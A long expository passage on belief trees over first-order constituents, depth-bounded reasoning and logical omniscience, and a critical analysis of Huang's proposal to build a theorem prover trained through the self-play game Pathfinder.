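Suppose again that each of the four depth-1 constituents has weight 1/4 and that each constituent divides its weight equally among its children. The constituent "there are individuals, and none has an arrow to itself" has 2^256 − 1 children. Only 255 of them pass the check at depth 2. Of these, 231 are consistent, and the other 24 are found to be inconsistent at depth 3. Two of the 24 contradict S, and every other surviving depth-2 constituent in the tree agrees with it.

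| Stage | Weight of each of the 24 impossible constituents | Weight of each of the 231 consistent ones | Belief in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | about 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| After the check at depth 2 | 1/1020 | 1/1020 | 509/510, or about 0.998 |
| After the check at depth 3 | 0 | 1/924 | 1 |

The agent was almost certain of S at the start only because nearly all its weight was on impossible constituents that happened to agree with S. When the check at depth 2 removed them, part of their weight went to the two constituents that contradict S. The 24 impossible constituents together rose from almost nothing to a weight of more than 2% before they fell to 0. They rose because an undetected contradiction gains weight from every refuted sibling, just as a genuine possibility does.

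### When the last change comes

An agent can tell that a belief of 1 in a sentence is final, because every constituent outside the sentence's normal form has weight 0 and will keep it. A belief of 0 is final for the same reason. A belief strictly between 0 and 1 may or may not be final. For example, an agent that has checked only depth 2 has a doubt of 1/510 about S, and it can't tell from its weights whether that doubt is about logic or about the world.

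No general test can fill this gap for a language with a relation like R. Assume the starting weights are fractions that an algorithm can compute. Every later stage is then computable too, because each check involves finitely many constituents. Now suppose an algorithm could compute, for any sentence, a stage after which belief in it never changes. Running the checks up to that stage would give the final belief, which is 1 exactly when the sentence is valid. This would decide validity for every sentence, which Church proved no algorithm can do.

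The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and no computable rate exists. If an algorithm could compute how many stages bring any given belief within any given positive margin of its final value, the final beliefs would be computable to any precision. But they form a coherent assignment that gives every consistent sentence positive probability, and no algorithm can compute such an assignment.

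The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about the agent's beliefs at a particular time. At every finite stage the tree is still computable, so infinitely many inconsistent constituents have positive weight. Beliefs about simple sentences can also be badly wrong. An agent with uniform weights that has checked only depth 1 still believes the valid sentence "if U then V" to a degree of about one in two billion. The theorem ensures that this belief will eventually be 1, but it sets no limit on how low the belief may be until then. The logical induction of Garrabrant and colleagues, by contrast, adds conditions on what an agent believes before it finds a proof.

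## What the agent is still assumed to know

An agent with a belief tree can doubt some valid sentences but not others. Its belief in a sentence depends only on the constituents in the sentence's normal form. If two sentences have the same normal form at a given depth, the agent must believe them to the same degree, even if a person would struggle to see that they are equivalent.

### Certainty without proof

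A sentence counts as true at a constituent, possible or impossible, if that constituent is on the sentence's list. The conversion procedure combines lists so that "φ or ψ" is true at a constituent exactly when φ is true or ψ is true there, and "not φ" is true there exactly when φ is not. The truth tables therefore hold even at constituents that describe impossible worlds. A propositional tautology is true in every row of its truth table, so its list contains every constituent and the agent believes it to degree 1.

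Peirce's law, "if ((if p then q) then p), then p", is an example. Pettigrew's student had to work through four truth-table rows to become sure of it. Let p be W, "for every x there is a y with P(x) if and only if P(y)", and let q be "some individual is red". The four rows then correspond to four groups of depth-2 constituents: 12 where W and q are both true, 4 where only W is, 228 where only q is, and 12 where neither is. All 256 are on the law's list from the beginning, so no choice of weights can represent a student who has checked two rows and is still unsure about the others.

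This agent's beliefs are a weighted average of assignments that obey the truth tables, so by de Finetti's theorem, a bookmaker who relies only on truth tables cannot inflict a sure loss on it. A bookmaker who knows more about quantifiers than the agent does can still inflict one.

This is a strong assumption, because deciding whether a sentence is a tautology is coNP-complete. A single false row in its truth table shows that a sentence is not a tautology, and a polynomial-time method for tautologies (one whose number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input) would give a polynomial-time method for every other problem whose negative answers have short proofs of this kind. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for tautologies, and most computer scientists expect that there is none.

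Using the tree still takes work, because the agent must first have the list of constituents at each depth. With n one-place predicates, an individual may have or lack each one, so there are 2ⁿ kinds of individual at depth 0. A depth-1 constituent specifies which of these kinds exist, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such constituents. A truth table for a compound of the ten sentences "something has P₁" through "something has P₁₀" has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, but the agent needs 2¹⁰²⁴ constituents, a number with 309 digits.

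The agent is also assumed to know some of the logic of quantifiers. "Something is red or round" and "something is red, or something is round" have the same list. If the language has no names, every depth-1 constituent is consistent, so the agent is certain of every valid depth-1 sentence before it checks anything. These sentences include "if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C" and the solutions to Lewis Carroll's logic puzzles, some of which have ten premises and are hard for a person to solve.

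The agent's ignorance begins at depth 2, where the reappearance test and the deletion test first have something to compare.

### One-place predicates after the check

Once the agent removes trivially inconsistent constituents, it also becomes omniscient about one-place predicates. In a language with only one-place predicates, the facts about y never mention x. A depth-2 constituent lists the combinations of properties that exist among the x, and then, for each kind of x, the combinations that exist among the y. The test for trivial inconsistency requires all these lists to match. Each depth-1 constituent therefore has only one refinement that can pass at depth 2 and, by the same argument, only one at every greater depth.

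With n one-place predicates, exactly 2^(2ⁿ) constituents pass the check at each depth, and all of them are consistent. An agent that has checked depth d is therefore certain of every valid sentence of that depth and gives every inconsistent one probability 0. Unlike with the arrow relation, it never has to look deeper. An algorithm can decide validity for one-place predicates, but none can do so in polynomial time, which in this case is proved and not just expected.

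### The scandal of deduction

Hintikka had a philosophical reason for treating relations differently. C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka added a "scandal of deduction". If a valid conclusion contains no information beyond its premises, it is hard to say what anyone learns from logic or mathematics.

D'Agostino and Floridi review two earlier answers. Carl Hempel held that a conclusion can be psychologically new to someone who had not noticed that the premises implied it, but never adds information. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the difficulty comes from imperfect notation, and that with a suitable notation we could see by inspection what follows from what. A truth table is such a notation for propositional logic. For first-order logic with relations, Church's theorem shows that no algorithm can translate every sentence into such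 a notation.

Hintikka answered by distinguishing depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which deduction can increase. Depth information uses the weights of an omniscient belief tree, while surface information uses the weights after the agent has removed only the inconsistencies it can find at a given depth.

In the arrow example, let A be "some individual has an outgoing arrow" and C be "some individual has an incoming arrow". In the tree used earlier, the check at depth 2 left two impossible constituents, each with weight 1/1020, in which A is true and C is false. "A and C" therefore rules out 1/510 more of the total weight than A does, so inferring C from A adds 1/510 to the agent's surface information. The check at depth 3 removes both constituents, so A and "A and C" then have the same probability and the inference adds no surface information.

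Such deductions require considering more individuals together than is needed to understand the premises or the conclusion. Hintikka called them synthetic, borrowing Kant's term for judgements that add something to the concepts they start from.

### Which deductions the account covers

Surface and depth information coincide for propositional logic and for the logic of one-place predicates, because the check finds every contradiction at its own depth. On Hintikka's account, no deduction in either logic is informative. The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected in 2008 that the account covers only a restricted class of deductions, and D'Agostino and Floridi agree.

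Even some deductions about relations add no surface information once the agent has applied the reappearance test at depth 2. For example, the test detects that "every individual has an arrow to itself" entails V, "every individual has an arrow running into it". Inferring V from U, "some individual has arrows running to every individual", does add surface information, because some constituents that pass the test at depth 2 have one individual with arrows to everything and another with no incoming arrow.

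D'Agostino and Floridi argue that Hintikka's complaint about incomputable measures of information also applies to his own treatment of propositional logic, because a measure is no more useful if an algorithm for it exists but would take far too long to run. They also point out that, if another widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is true, some tautologies have no proof of manageable length in any proof system. People might then be unable even to show each other that an argument's premises contain its conclusion.

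Hintikka's distinction still has merit. For a propositional sentence with n letters, we know in advance that 2ⁿ rows will settle the question, whereas no algorithm can compute how deep to search for a contradiction among relations. D'Agostino and Floridi accept that this difference matters, and that it gives an objective sense in which propositional logic is tautological. Hintikka was also classifying the steps in an argument rather than measuring its difficulty. A geometer who draws an auxiliary line introduces a new object, but someone who fills in a thousand rows of a truth table does not. Most of mathematics is about relations, so the deductions he covered include many of those that made deduction seem valuable.

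These points support Hintikka's thesis about what makes an argument synthetic, but they do not help an agent that lacks the time to check all 2ⁿ rows.

### Depth as a count of suppositions

D'Agostino and Floridi propose a different kind of depth, which applies to propositional reasoning. For each sentence, they consider whether an agent holds the information that it is true, the information that it is false, or neither. In an ordinary truth table, every sentence is either true or false. Under their approach, an agent can know "A or B" without knowing which of the two is true.

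At depth 0, the agent uses only information it already holds. The main rules are these:

| Information held | What the agent may add |
|---|---|
| "A and B" | A, and also B |
| A, together with B | "A and B" |
| A | "A or B" |
| "A or B", together with "not A" | B |
| "if A then B", together with A | B |
| "if A then B", together with "not B" | "not A" |
| B, or else "not A" | "if A then B" |
| A, together with "not B" | "not (if A then B)" |

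Every rule needs some information to start from, so a depth-0 agent with no premises can prove nothing, not even "p or not p".

To go deeper, the agent supposes that some sentence A is true, then supposes that it is false, and keeps whatever follows either way. D’Agostino and Floridi call such a supposition "virtual information", because the premises do not contain it. The depth of an inference is the number of these suppositions that the agent must nest inside one another. Writing Γ for the premises, φ follows from Γ at depth k (for k of at least 1) if it already follows at depth k − 1, or if there is a sentence A such that

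- φ follows from Γ and A at depth k − 1, and
- φ follows from Γ and "not A" at depth k − 1.

A supposition that leads to a contradiction drops out, since anything follows from it.

Peirce's law has depth 1. The agent can prove it by considering two cases, p and "not p", instead of the four rows of the truth table. If p is true, the law is true because it is a conditional that ends in p. If p is false, "if p then q" is true, so "if (if p then q) then p" has a true first part and a false second part, which makes it false. It is also the first part of the law, and a conditional whose first part is false is true, so the law is true in this case too.

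Finding a contradiction can also require suppositions. Take the four premises "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". No row of the truth table satisfies them all, but at depth 0 the agent finds no contradiction, because it cannot use any of the disjunctions without first knowing something about p or q. At depth 1 it finds the contradiction by supposing p and then "not p", each of which gives both q and "not q". With three letters, p, q and r, and all eight three-part disjunctions of this form, supposing p leaves four two-part disjunctions about q and r, so the agent must make a second supposition inside the first.

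Reasoning at any fixed depth takes polynomial time. Suppose the sentences in a problem have n parts in total, and the agent makes suppositions only about those parts. At depth 0, each useful step settles at least one part, and D'Agostino and Floridi give a procedure whose running time grows with the square of the input's length. Each further level multiplies the work by at most 2n, because there are n parts to try and two cases for each. For 100 parts, this is very roughly ten thousand steps at depth 0 and 400 million at depth 2. By comparison, a truth table for 50 letters has about 10¹⁵ rows. D'Agostino, Gabbay and Modgil (2020) show in *Normality, Non-contamination and Logical Depth in Classical Natural Deduction* that the inferences available at depth k converge to the whole of classical propositional logic as k increases. The exponent in the running time also rises with k, so the hierarchy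 does not give a polynomial-time method for all tautologies. *Depth-bounded Reasoning* (D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024) develops the propositional theory at book length.

Depth in this sense is an imperfect measure of effort too. A chain of a thousand steps, each inferring B from A and "if A then B", has depth 0, although no person would find its conclusion immediate. In an abstract in LUCI Lab's *Logic and Bounded Rationality*, from an online workshop in February 2026, D'Agostino calls depth a central open issue and suggests that there may be no single right measure. Another abstract, by Federica Conte, describes a comparison of the predictions of depth-bounded logic and a rival psychological theory with test answers from more than 36,000 applicants to psychology programs at Italian universities. The test included 34 propositional problems of varying complexity. Conte reports that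 the predictions matched the answers in some cases and did worse in others.

### Adding quantifiers

The propositional method does not limit reasoning about individuals. *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2021) combines it with ideas from Hintikka to produce a series of approximations to first-order logic. An algorithm can decide what follows at each level, but it is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

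D'Agostino and Larese explain in *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction* that this system has analytic rules, which work with the individuals already in the argument, and synthetic rules, which introduce new ones. They also propose a measure of how many individuals a reader must consider together to understand a formula, and regard it as better than Hintikka's. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic*, by D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025), presents the most recent version of the system, including its rules and an informational meaning for the quantifiers.

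Separating the two kinds of effort explains the examples. To infer C from A, someone names an individual a that has an arrow to an individual b, notes that b has an incoming arrow, and concludes that something has an incoming arrow. This introduces new individuals without any suppositions, while proving Peirce's law requires a supposition but no new individuals. A belief tree limits only the number of individuals, so Peirce's law is obvious to the agent, who still has to discover that C follows from A.

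Gerhard Lakemeyer described another approach at the LUCI Lab workshop. An agent starts from any set of first-order sentences and at level 0 believes only these and their simple consequences. It believes every other consequence at some higher level, and reasoning at any given level is tractable under what Lakemeyer calls reasonable assumptions. His worlds use three truth values, so a sentence can be undecided in a world.

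### Depth-bounded probabilities

Paolo Baldi and Hykel Hosni have extended the propositional method to degrees of belief. They use belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s to represent evidence that does not settle every question. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The evidence gives weight 1/3 to "red" and 2/3 to "black or yellow". None of it supports "black" in particular, so the belief in "black" is 0. But the weight on "black or yellow" is compatible with "black", so the probability of "black" could be as high as 2/3. Belief functions therefore give each sentence a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number.

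With depth-bounded logic, the bounds also depend on how well the agent reasons. Suppose an agent puts 0.6 of its weight on the evidence "if p then q, and if not p then q" and the remaining 0.4 on no evidence. At depth 0 the agent cannot derive q, so its bounds for q are 0 and 1. At depth 1 it supposes p, then "not p", and derives q both times, so the lower bound rises to 0.6. For Peirce's law, the bounds are 0 and 1 at depth 0, and both are 1 at depth 1. In *Depth-bounded Belief Functions*, Baldi and Hosni (2020) write that "higher logical abilities" generally give a sharper measure of uncertainty, and they identify the conditions under which the bounds converge to an ordinary probability.

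Deciding whether any coherent assignment contains a given set of probabilities for several sentences is hard in general, because it includes the problem of deciding whether a propositional sentence is consistent. Baldi, D'Agostino and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-Bounded Approximations of Probability*, show that a depth-bounded version can be solved in polynomial time. Baldi and Hosni strengthen the theory in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) and prove that reasoning with their approximations is tractable under certain restrictions.

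Baldi and Hosni rule out contradictions that appear only at greater depth, which excludes the situation that belief trees represent. They do this to prevent an agent's lower bound for a sentence from exceeding its upper bound. Suppose that 0.1 of an agent's weight is on evidence that contains a hidden contradiction, and that the other 0.9 supports q. When the agent can find the contradiction, the bad evidence supports both q and "not q", so the lower bound for q becomes 1 and the upper bound falls to 0.9. Huang's agent can start with weight on such contradictions and renormalise to move it elsewhere when it finds them. It can do this only for contradictions about quantifiers, since its constituents never violate the truth tables.

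### Bjerring's dilemma

Jens Christian Bjerring has argued that this kind of trade-off is hard to avoid. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, he wants to model an agent that is not omniscient but always draws conclusions that are one step away. A contradiction is "blatant" if it takes at most one step to expose, and "subtle" otherwise. The agent should consider some subtly impossible worlds possible, but no blatantly impossible ones.

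Bjerring proves that this cannot be done in propositional logic with maximal worlds, because every impossible maximal world is blatantly impossible. A maximal world contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. If it also satisfies the truth table for "if", then the truth values of its simplest sentences correctly determine all the others, and the world is possible. An impossible maximal world must therefore violate a truth table somewhere. For example, it may contain A, "if A then B" and "not B", and one step of inference reveals the contradiction.

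For example, a maximal world in which Peirce's law is false always contains an error that can be found in one step. The error may be in the outermost "if". If it isn't, the world contains "if (if p then q) then p" and "not p". It must also contain either "if p then q" or its negation. If it contains "if p then q", one step gives p, which contradicts "not p". If it contains the negation, one step again gives p, because a conditional is false only when its first part is true.

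An agent that considers only maximal worlds must either allow blatant contradictions or be omniscient about propositional logic. Huang's agent is omniscient about it, because each infinite path through the agent's tree settles every sentence and obeys the truth tables. Whenever the agent is certain of A and of "if A then B", it is also certain of B, however long the chain of such steps.

Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics, and the completeness theorem for constituents provides one for logic with quantifiers. If an infinite path describes an impossible world, then at some depth it passes through a trivially inconsistent constituent. In this sense, every maximal impossible world in the tree has an obvious fault, but the fault may be at a depth the agent hasn't reached.

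An agent that has gone only to depth 2 relies on descriptions that are not maximal, since they leave deeper sentences undecided. One is the constituent in which arrows leave but never arrive. A natural way to refute it uses the sentence "for all x and y, if an arrow runs from x to y, then some z has an arrow to y". This sentence has depth 3, so the constituent leaves it undecided and thereby remains subtly impossible, whereas a maximal world would have to make it true or false and would then contain an error that is easy to find. Bjerring's theorem does not rule out partial worlds like this constituent, and Bjerring regards them as the most promising way forward. It is unclear how partial they may be, but quantifier depth is one precise way to specify this.

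The agent described by a depth-indexed belief tree is not quite the one Bjerring wanted. At depth 2 it still doubts that arrows must arrive somewhere, yet it is certain of tautologies that no logician could verify in a lifetime. Bjerring also doubts that the length or form of a sentence can show whether a contradiction is subtle. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is short and has few quantifiers, but neither it nor its negation is blatantly inconsistent.

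A tree could represent ignorance of propositional logic only if its descriptions were partial in that respect too. One description might contain the four disjunctions about p and q given earlier but leave p open. Its weight would count towards neither p nor "not p", so the agent's beliefs in those two sentences would add to less than 1. The agent's beliefs would have the upper and lower bounds of a belief function, and would no longer satisfy Huang's rule that B(not φ) = 1 − B(φ).

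## Turning beliefs into a theorem prover

Huang introduced belief trees as part of a design for a machine that learns to prove theorems. The machine has degrees of belief in mathematical claims, improves them by playing a game, and converts them into proofs.

### From beliefs to proofs

Huang's prover returns "proved" for a sentence φ if B(φ) = 1, meaning that the constituents in φ's normal form have a total weight of exactly 1. Otherwise it returns "not proved". In the one-predicate example, the agent at first believes W only to degree 0.36, so the prover returns "not proved". After the trivial-inconsistency check and renormalisation, the agent's belief in W is 1, so the prover returns "proved".

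A prover is sound if every sentence it declares proved is valid. It is complete if it declares every valid sentence proved.

The prover is sound if the tree is reasonable. Suppose φ is not valid, so some structure makes it false. That structure fits exactly one constituent of φ's depth. This constituent is not in φ's normal form, because any structure that fits a constituent in the normal form makes φ true. Since a structure fits it, the constituent is consistent and therefore not trivially inconsistent, so a reasonable tree gives it positive weight. The weights at each depth add up to 1, so the constituents in φ's normal form have a total weight below 1, and the prover does not accept φ.

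Huang's proof assumes that φ is inconsistent, so it shows only that the prover never accepts a contradiction. A soundness proof should assume instead that φ is not valid. The argument requires only that every consistent constituent in the tree has positive weight. Renormalisation preserves this property as long as the agent refutes only inconsistent constituents, so the prover stays sound as the agent learns.

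With an omniscient tree, the prover is also complete, because every constituent outside a valid sentence's normal form is inconsistent and so has weight 0.

No algorithm can compute an omniscient tree for a language with a relation like R, but an agent can rerun the prover after each round of refutations. Its belief in any valid sentence reaches 1 after finitely many rounds, so it eventually proves every valid sentence. This procedure is the same as the earlier method for refuting "not φ", because the agent proves φ exactly when it has eliminated every constituent outside φ's normal form.

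The prover's answer therefore depends only on which constituents have weight 0. Two agents that have eliminated the same constituents prove the same sentences, however they divide their belief among the rest. The prover can use the positive weights only to guide its search, for example to choose which constituents to examine first.

### Why near-certainty is not enough

A less strict prover, which accepts any sentence believed to degree at least 1 − ε for some small ε, can accept sentences that are not valid, because an error of any size is enough to lose validity, as Huang's 2020 paper points out. For example, the uninformative agent believes U, "some individual has arrows running to every individual", to degree 1 − 2^−32. A prover with ε set to one in a billion would accept U, which is false in the structure with two individuals whose only arrows run from each to the other.

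Better weights do not solve the problem. In the language with R, the number of consistent constituents grows without limit as the depth increases, but their total weight at any depth is at most 1. So for any ε > 0, some consistent constituent δ at some depth has a weight below ε. Even an omniscient agent then believes "not δ" to a degree above 1 − ε, although "not δ" is not valid.

A prover with a threshold can also accept sentences that cannot all be true. Suppose each of the 256 depth-2 constituents in the one-predicate language has weight 1/256, and the prover accepts any belief above 0.99. For each constituent δ, the agent believes "not δ" to degree 255/256, or about 0.996. The prover therefore accepts all 256 negations, although one of the constituents must be true. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox has the same form. In a large fair lottery, one can be nearly certain that each ticket will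 lose while knowing that some ticket will win.

A prover that accepts only sentences with probability exactly 1 can still accept an invalid sentence if the agent gives weight 0 to even one consistent constituent. Suppose an agent with weight 1/4 on each of the four depth-1 constituents mistakenly refutes "there are red individuals and no others" and sets its weight to 0. After renormalisation, the other three have weight 1/3 each. The prover now accepts "if there are individuals, some of them are not red", which is not valid. Renormalising again doesn't correct the error, because the refuted constituent stays at weight 0.

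The agent has in effect adopted an extra axiom. It proves everything that follows from that axiom, but it never proves both a sentence and its negation, because its beliefs in the two still add up to 1.

Rounding could cause the same error. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 1 − 2^−512 to 1, and 2^−512 is the weight of a single depth-2 constituent in the uninformative tree for R. A safer program would check whether any constituent outside the normal form has positive weight, instead of adding up the weights.

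### The game of Pathfinder

Huang devised a game called Pathfinder to teach an agent which constituents are inconsistent. Two players take turns, starting from the root of the tree. The player whose turn it is receives a constituent and has two options:

- Select one of its refinements, one level deeper, and pass that to the opponent.
- Challenge the constituent as inconsistent, which ends the game. The challenger wins if the constituent is inconsistent and loses if it is consistent.

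Huang's formal definition of the winner doesn't match this rule. It makes the same player win whenever the constituent is inconsistent, no matter who issued the challenge, so the opponent would lose by challenging correctly and win by challenging wrongly. Reversing the outcome when the opponent challenges corrects the definition.

Selecting a refinement can expose a contradiction. Suppose one player, Ann, selects "there are individuals, and none has an arrow to itself". Her opponent, Bob, replies with the depth-2 constituent in which individuals have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. This constituent passes the check at its own depth, so Ann may not notice anything wrong with it. But if she does not challenge it, she has to select one of its refinements, all of which are trivially inconsistent, and Bob can then challenge and win.

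A player who receives an inconsistent constituent should challenge immediately, because all its refinements are inconsistent. A player who receives a consistent constituent should select a consistent refinement, and there is always at least one. If both players do this, the game never ends, so neither has a winning strategy.

### The referee's problem

A referee has to rule on each challenge. If it used the earlier refutation procedure, it would eventually uphold every correct challenge, but it could never reject a wrong one, because the procedure runs forever on a consistent constituent. Huang acknowledges that the game therefore needs an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no algorithm can settle.

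Huang proposes a computable substitute, a referee that looks e levels deeper, for some fixed e, and upholds a challenge if every refinement at that depth is trivially inconsistent. This referee never upholds a wrong challenge, but it can reject a correct one. For example, it rejects a challenge to the constituent in which arrows leave but never arrive when e = 0, but upholds it when e = 1.

As e increases, the ruling on any given constituent eventually becomes correct and stays correct. This depends on the completeness theorem, which Nelte proved for the stronger check, so the referee should use that check. But no algorithm can compute, for every depth, how large e must be. An agent that trains with a small e learns which contradictions the check can find within e levels, which is easier than learning which constituents are inconsistent.

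Examples can settle some of the remaining cases. Huang's 2020 paper combines refutations with known structures, since a structure that fits a constituent shows that the constituent is consistent. A referee that searched through finite structures while refining the constituent could reject many wrong challenges with certainty, but it would never decide constituents that fit only infinite structures. Examples are also less efficient than refutations, because a structure can confirm only one constituent of a given depth, while a proof can eliminate many.

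### Why an omniscient player loses

Huang describes a strategy for an agent that plays according to its belief tree. When the agent receives a constituent δ, it proceeds as follows:

1. If all of δ's refinements have weight 0, challenge.
2. Otherwise, challenge with probability 1 − H(δ).
3. If this does not produce a challenge, select a refinement with probability proportional to its weight.

Huang claims that an omniscient agent with this strategy plays optimally, challenging only inconsistent constituents and selecting only consistent ones. The agent does select only consistent constituents, but it also challenges consistent ones. The proof does not cover step 2 when the weight of δ is between 0 and 1.

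Suppose that two omniscient agents play in the one-predicate language, and that both give weight 1/4 to each of the four consistent constituents at every depth from 1 onwards. Ann does not challenge the root, which has weight 1, and selects a depth-1 constituent. Bob receives a consistent constituent of weight 1/4, so he challenges it with probability 3/4 and loses. If he selects its consistent refinement instead, that also has weight 1/4, and Ann challenges it with probability 3/4. Ann's overall probability of winning is

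3/4 + (1/4)² × 3/4 + (1/4)⁴ × 3/4 + … = 4/5,

and Bob's is 1/5. These players know all of logic and should play for ever, but the game almost always ends within a few moves, with a mistaken challenge.

The mistakes become more frequent as the weights get smaller. In the arrow example, each of the 231 consistent depth-2 constituents that describe individuals without arrows to themselves has weight 1/924 after the check at depth 3. An agent that received one of them would challenge it 923 times out of 924. Huang's claim is true for a complete theory, because only one constituent at each depth is consistent and it has weight 1.

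The strategy is mistaken because H(δ) is the agent's confidence that δ describes the actual world, while a challenge depends on whether δ describes any possible world. Someone about to roll a die gives a six a probability of 1/6 but is certain that a six is possible. Similarly, the weights of the four consistent constituents must add up to 1, even though an omniscient agent should be fully confident that each is consistent.

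One repair is to give each constituent δ a second number, C(δ), for the agent's confidence that δ is consistent. C(δ) is 0 if the agent has refuted δ, 1 if it knows a structure that fits δ, and otherwise a number from 0 to 1. These numbers do not have to add to 1 at each depth. But C of a constituent must be at least as large as C of any of its refinements, because a structure that fits the refinement also fits the constituent. For an omniscient agent, C is always 0 or 1, and the agent plays optimally if it challenges when C is 0 and otherwise selects a refinement with C = 1.

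C can also guide an agent that is unsure. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Challenging δ then has an expected value of

(1 − C(δ)) − C(δ) = 1 − 2C(δ).

Against an opponent who never makes a mistake, an agent that selects a refinement loses if δ is inconsistent and at best draws if it is consistent, so the expected value of selecting is at most −(1 − C(δ)). Challenging is better whenever C(δ) is below 2/3. Above that, the choice depends on how well the agent can pick out a consistent refinement.

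The scores in Huang's 2020 paper partly separate the two questions, because they need not add up to 1. But they still depend on the share of known structures that fit each constituent. If α = 1 and there are ten known structures, five that fit one constituent and five that fit another, each constituent scores only 6/11. Yet both are certainly consistent, since a single structure that fits a constituent is enough to show that it is consistent.

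### Learning through self-play

Huang proposes to train a Pathfinder player by having it play against itself, as programs have done to learn Go and chess at a superhuman level. A function with adjustable parameters takes the sequence of constituents so far and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the expected result. The program uses these probabilities to choose moves for both sides. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. If neither side challenges within a fixed number of moves, the game is a draw and each side receives 0. Training is meant to bring the move probabilities close to the weights of an omniscient tree.

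The program could instead learn from a fixed set of constituents labelled "consistent" or "inconsistent". Huang points out that such training usually assumes independent examples, whereas constituents are related by refinement. In Pathfinder, the player learns from whole sequences of related constituents.

Players of Pathfinder can also learn from independent sentences, which are neither valid nor inconsistent. A program that tries to prove or refute each sentence can do neither with an independent one, so it has no success to learn from. In Pathfinder, "there are red individuals and no others" is independent, but a player who challenges it loses and can learn from the loss. More generally, a consistent constituent is independent whenever another constituent of the same depth is also consistent. Losing a challenge is fully reliable evidence of consistency only when the referee is an oracle,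 because the computable referee also rejects challenges to contradictions that it has not found.

However, a program can play well and still produce bad weights. A player can select "there are no individuals" at the root and then its consistent refinement at every later depth. If two copies of a program always do this, they draw every game and learn nothing about any other kind of world. If their move probabilities became the weights of a tree, every other consistent constituent would have weight 0, and the prover would count "there are no individuals" as proved. Starting the games from many different constituents would make this less likely.

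Huang warns that training must never reduce a weight to 0 unless the agent knows that the constituent is inconsistent. Neural networks usually produce probabilities with a function whose values are always positive, which protects soundness but prevents the network from eliminating any constituent. The prover would need a separate record of refuted constituents, and the network could suggest where to look for the next refutation. When the agent finds one, it can renormalise the tree.

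To measure progress, Huang suggests counting how many theorems in a test collection the agent proves. Another measure is how often it gives true statements a belief close to 1 and false ones a belief close to 0. The 2019 paper reports no implementation or experiment, and Huang describes its analysis as a thought experiment.

### Choosing what to conjecture

A mathematician also has to decide which statements are worth trying to prove. Huang treats this as model selection, the statistical problem of choosing a hypothesis that fits well without being too complex. A conjecture of depth d is any set D of constituents of that depth, and it states that one of them is true. The agent ranks these sets by a score that favours conjectures that are probable, informative and of moderate size:

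score(D) = c(n) × B(D) × E(D) / log₂ n.

Here n is the number of constituents in D, and B(D) is their total weight. E(D) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of a probability distribution with one outcome for each constituent in D with positive weight and one more for all the remaining weight. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the outcomes with positive probability p. Dividing by log₂ n, the entropy of n equally likely outcomes, keeps large sets from scoring well only because of their size. The designer chooses c, a positive function that must be concave, so each extra constituent adds no more to it than the one before. If every constituent in D has weight 0, the score is 0.

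Take an omniscient agent with weight 1/4 on each of the four depth-1 constituents, and let c(n) = n(5 − n). All conjectures of the same size then have the same score:

| Constituents in D | c(n) | B(D) | E(D) | log₂ n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |

The best conjectures, including "There are individuals", each exclude one constituent. This result depends on the choice of c. If c were always 1, the scores would be 0.75, 0.95 and 1, and the agent would prefer the conjecture that excludes nothing.

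The formula fails for a set with only one constituent, because log₂ 1 = 0. If the agent is omniscient and the theory is complete, the formula also fails to rank conjectures. One constituent has all the weight, so the entropy is 0, and every conjecture with at least two constituents scores 0. Huang claims that an omniscient agent always ranks a conjecture with a consistent constituent above one without any, but in this case the two tie.

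Huang also calls the higher-ranked conjectures "true statements", but they are only consistent. "There are individuals" is false in the empty structure, so it has a high score and no proof. The score identifies statements that may be informative about the intended world but that the agent might never prove from logic alone.

In Pathfinder, an agent can use the ranking to narrow its choice of moves. It scores sets of refinements of the current constituent, takes the best set, and selects a member with probability proportional to its weight. Huang's version keeps the faulty rule for challenges. Huang also suggests limiting conjectures to those that come from a chosen list of sentences, because most sets of constituents cannot be stated compactly.

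Older programs search through sentences directly. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, looked for the strongest statements without a known counterexample, and some of its conjectures led to mathematical research. Huang's score does not depend on the order in which a program lists sentences, but the number of sets to rank is enormous.

Huang's 2020 paper starts instead from a list of sentences and estimates how likely each is to imply each of the others, mostly from the share of known structures in which the implication holds. It then orders the conjectures using principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. Huang suggests that an agent should explore by working on conjectures with no known examples, or look for likely successes among those with no known counterexamples. But principal component analysis ranks combinations of sentences,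 so the agent would need another rule to rank individual ones.

Programs that do learn to prove theorems through self-play also have trouble choosing good conjectures. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) describe systems in which a conjecturer supplies theorems for a prover to practise on and a verifier checks the proofs. They note that the conjecturer tends to produce artificially complex theorems instead of fundamental ones.

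## The size of the tree and coarser versions of it

The prover, the training game and the score for conjectures all require the agent to have a belief tree, but the tree is too large for any computer to store. With a single relation, it already has 2^512 constituents at depth 2. Huang concedes that the ideas are not practical without modification, and suggests treating many constituents as one.

### What the growth rules out

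An agent cannot store a separate weight for each depth-2 constituent, because there are 2^512 of them, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. At first the agent can store a rule such as "1/2^512 each" instead, but every refutation adds exceptions to the rule.

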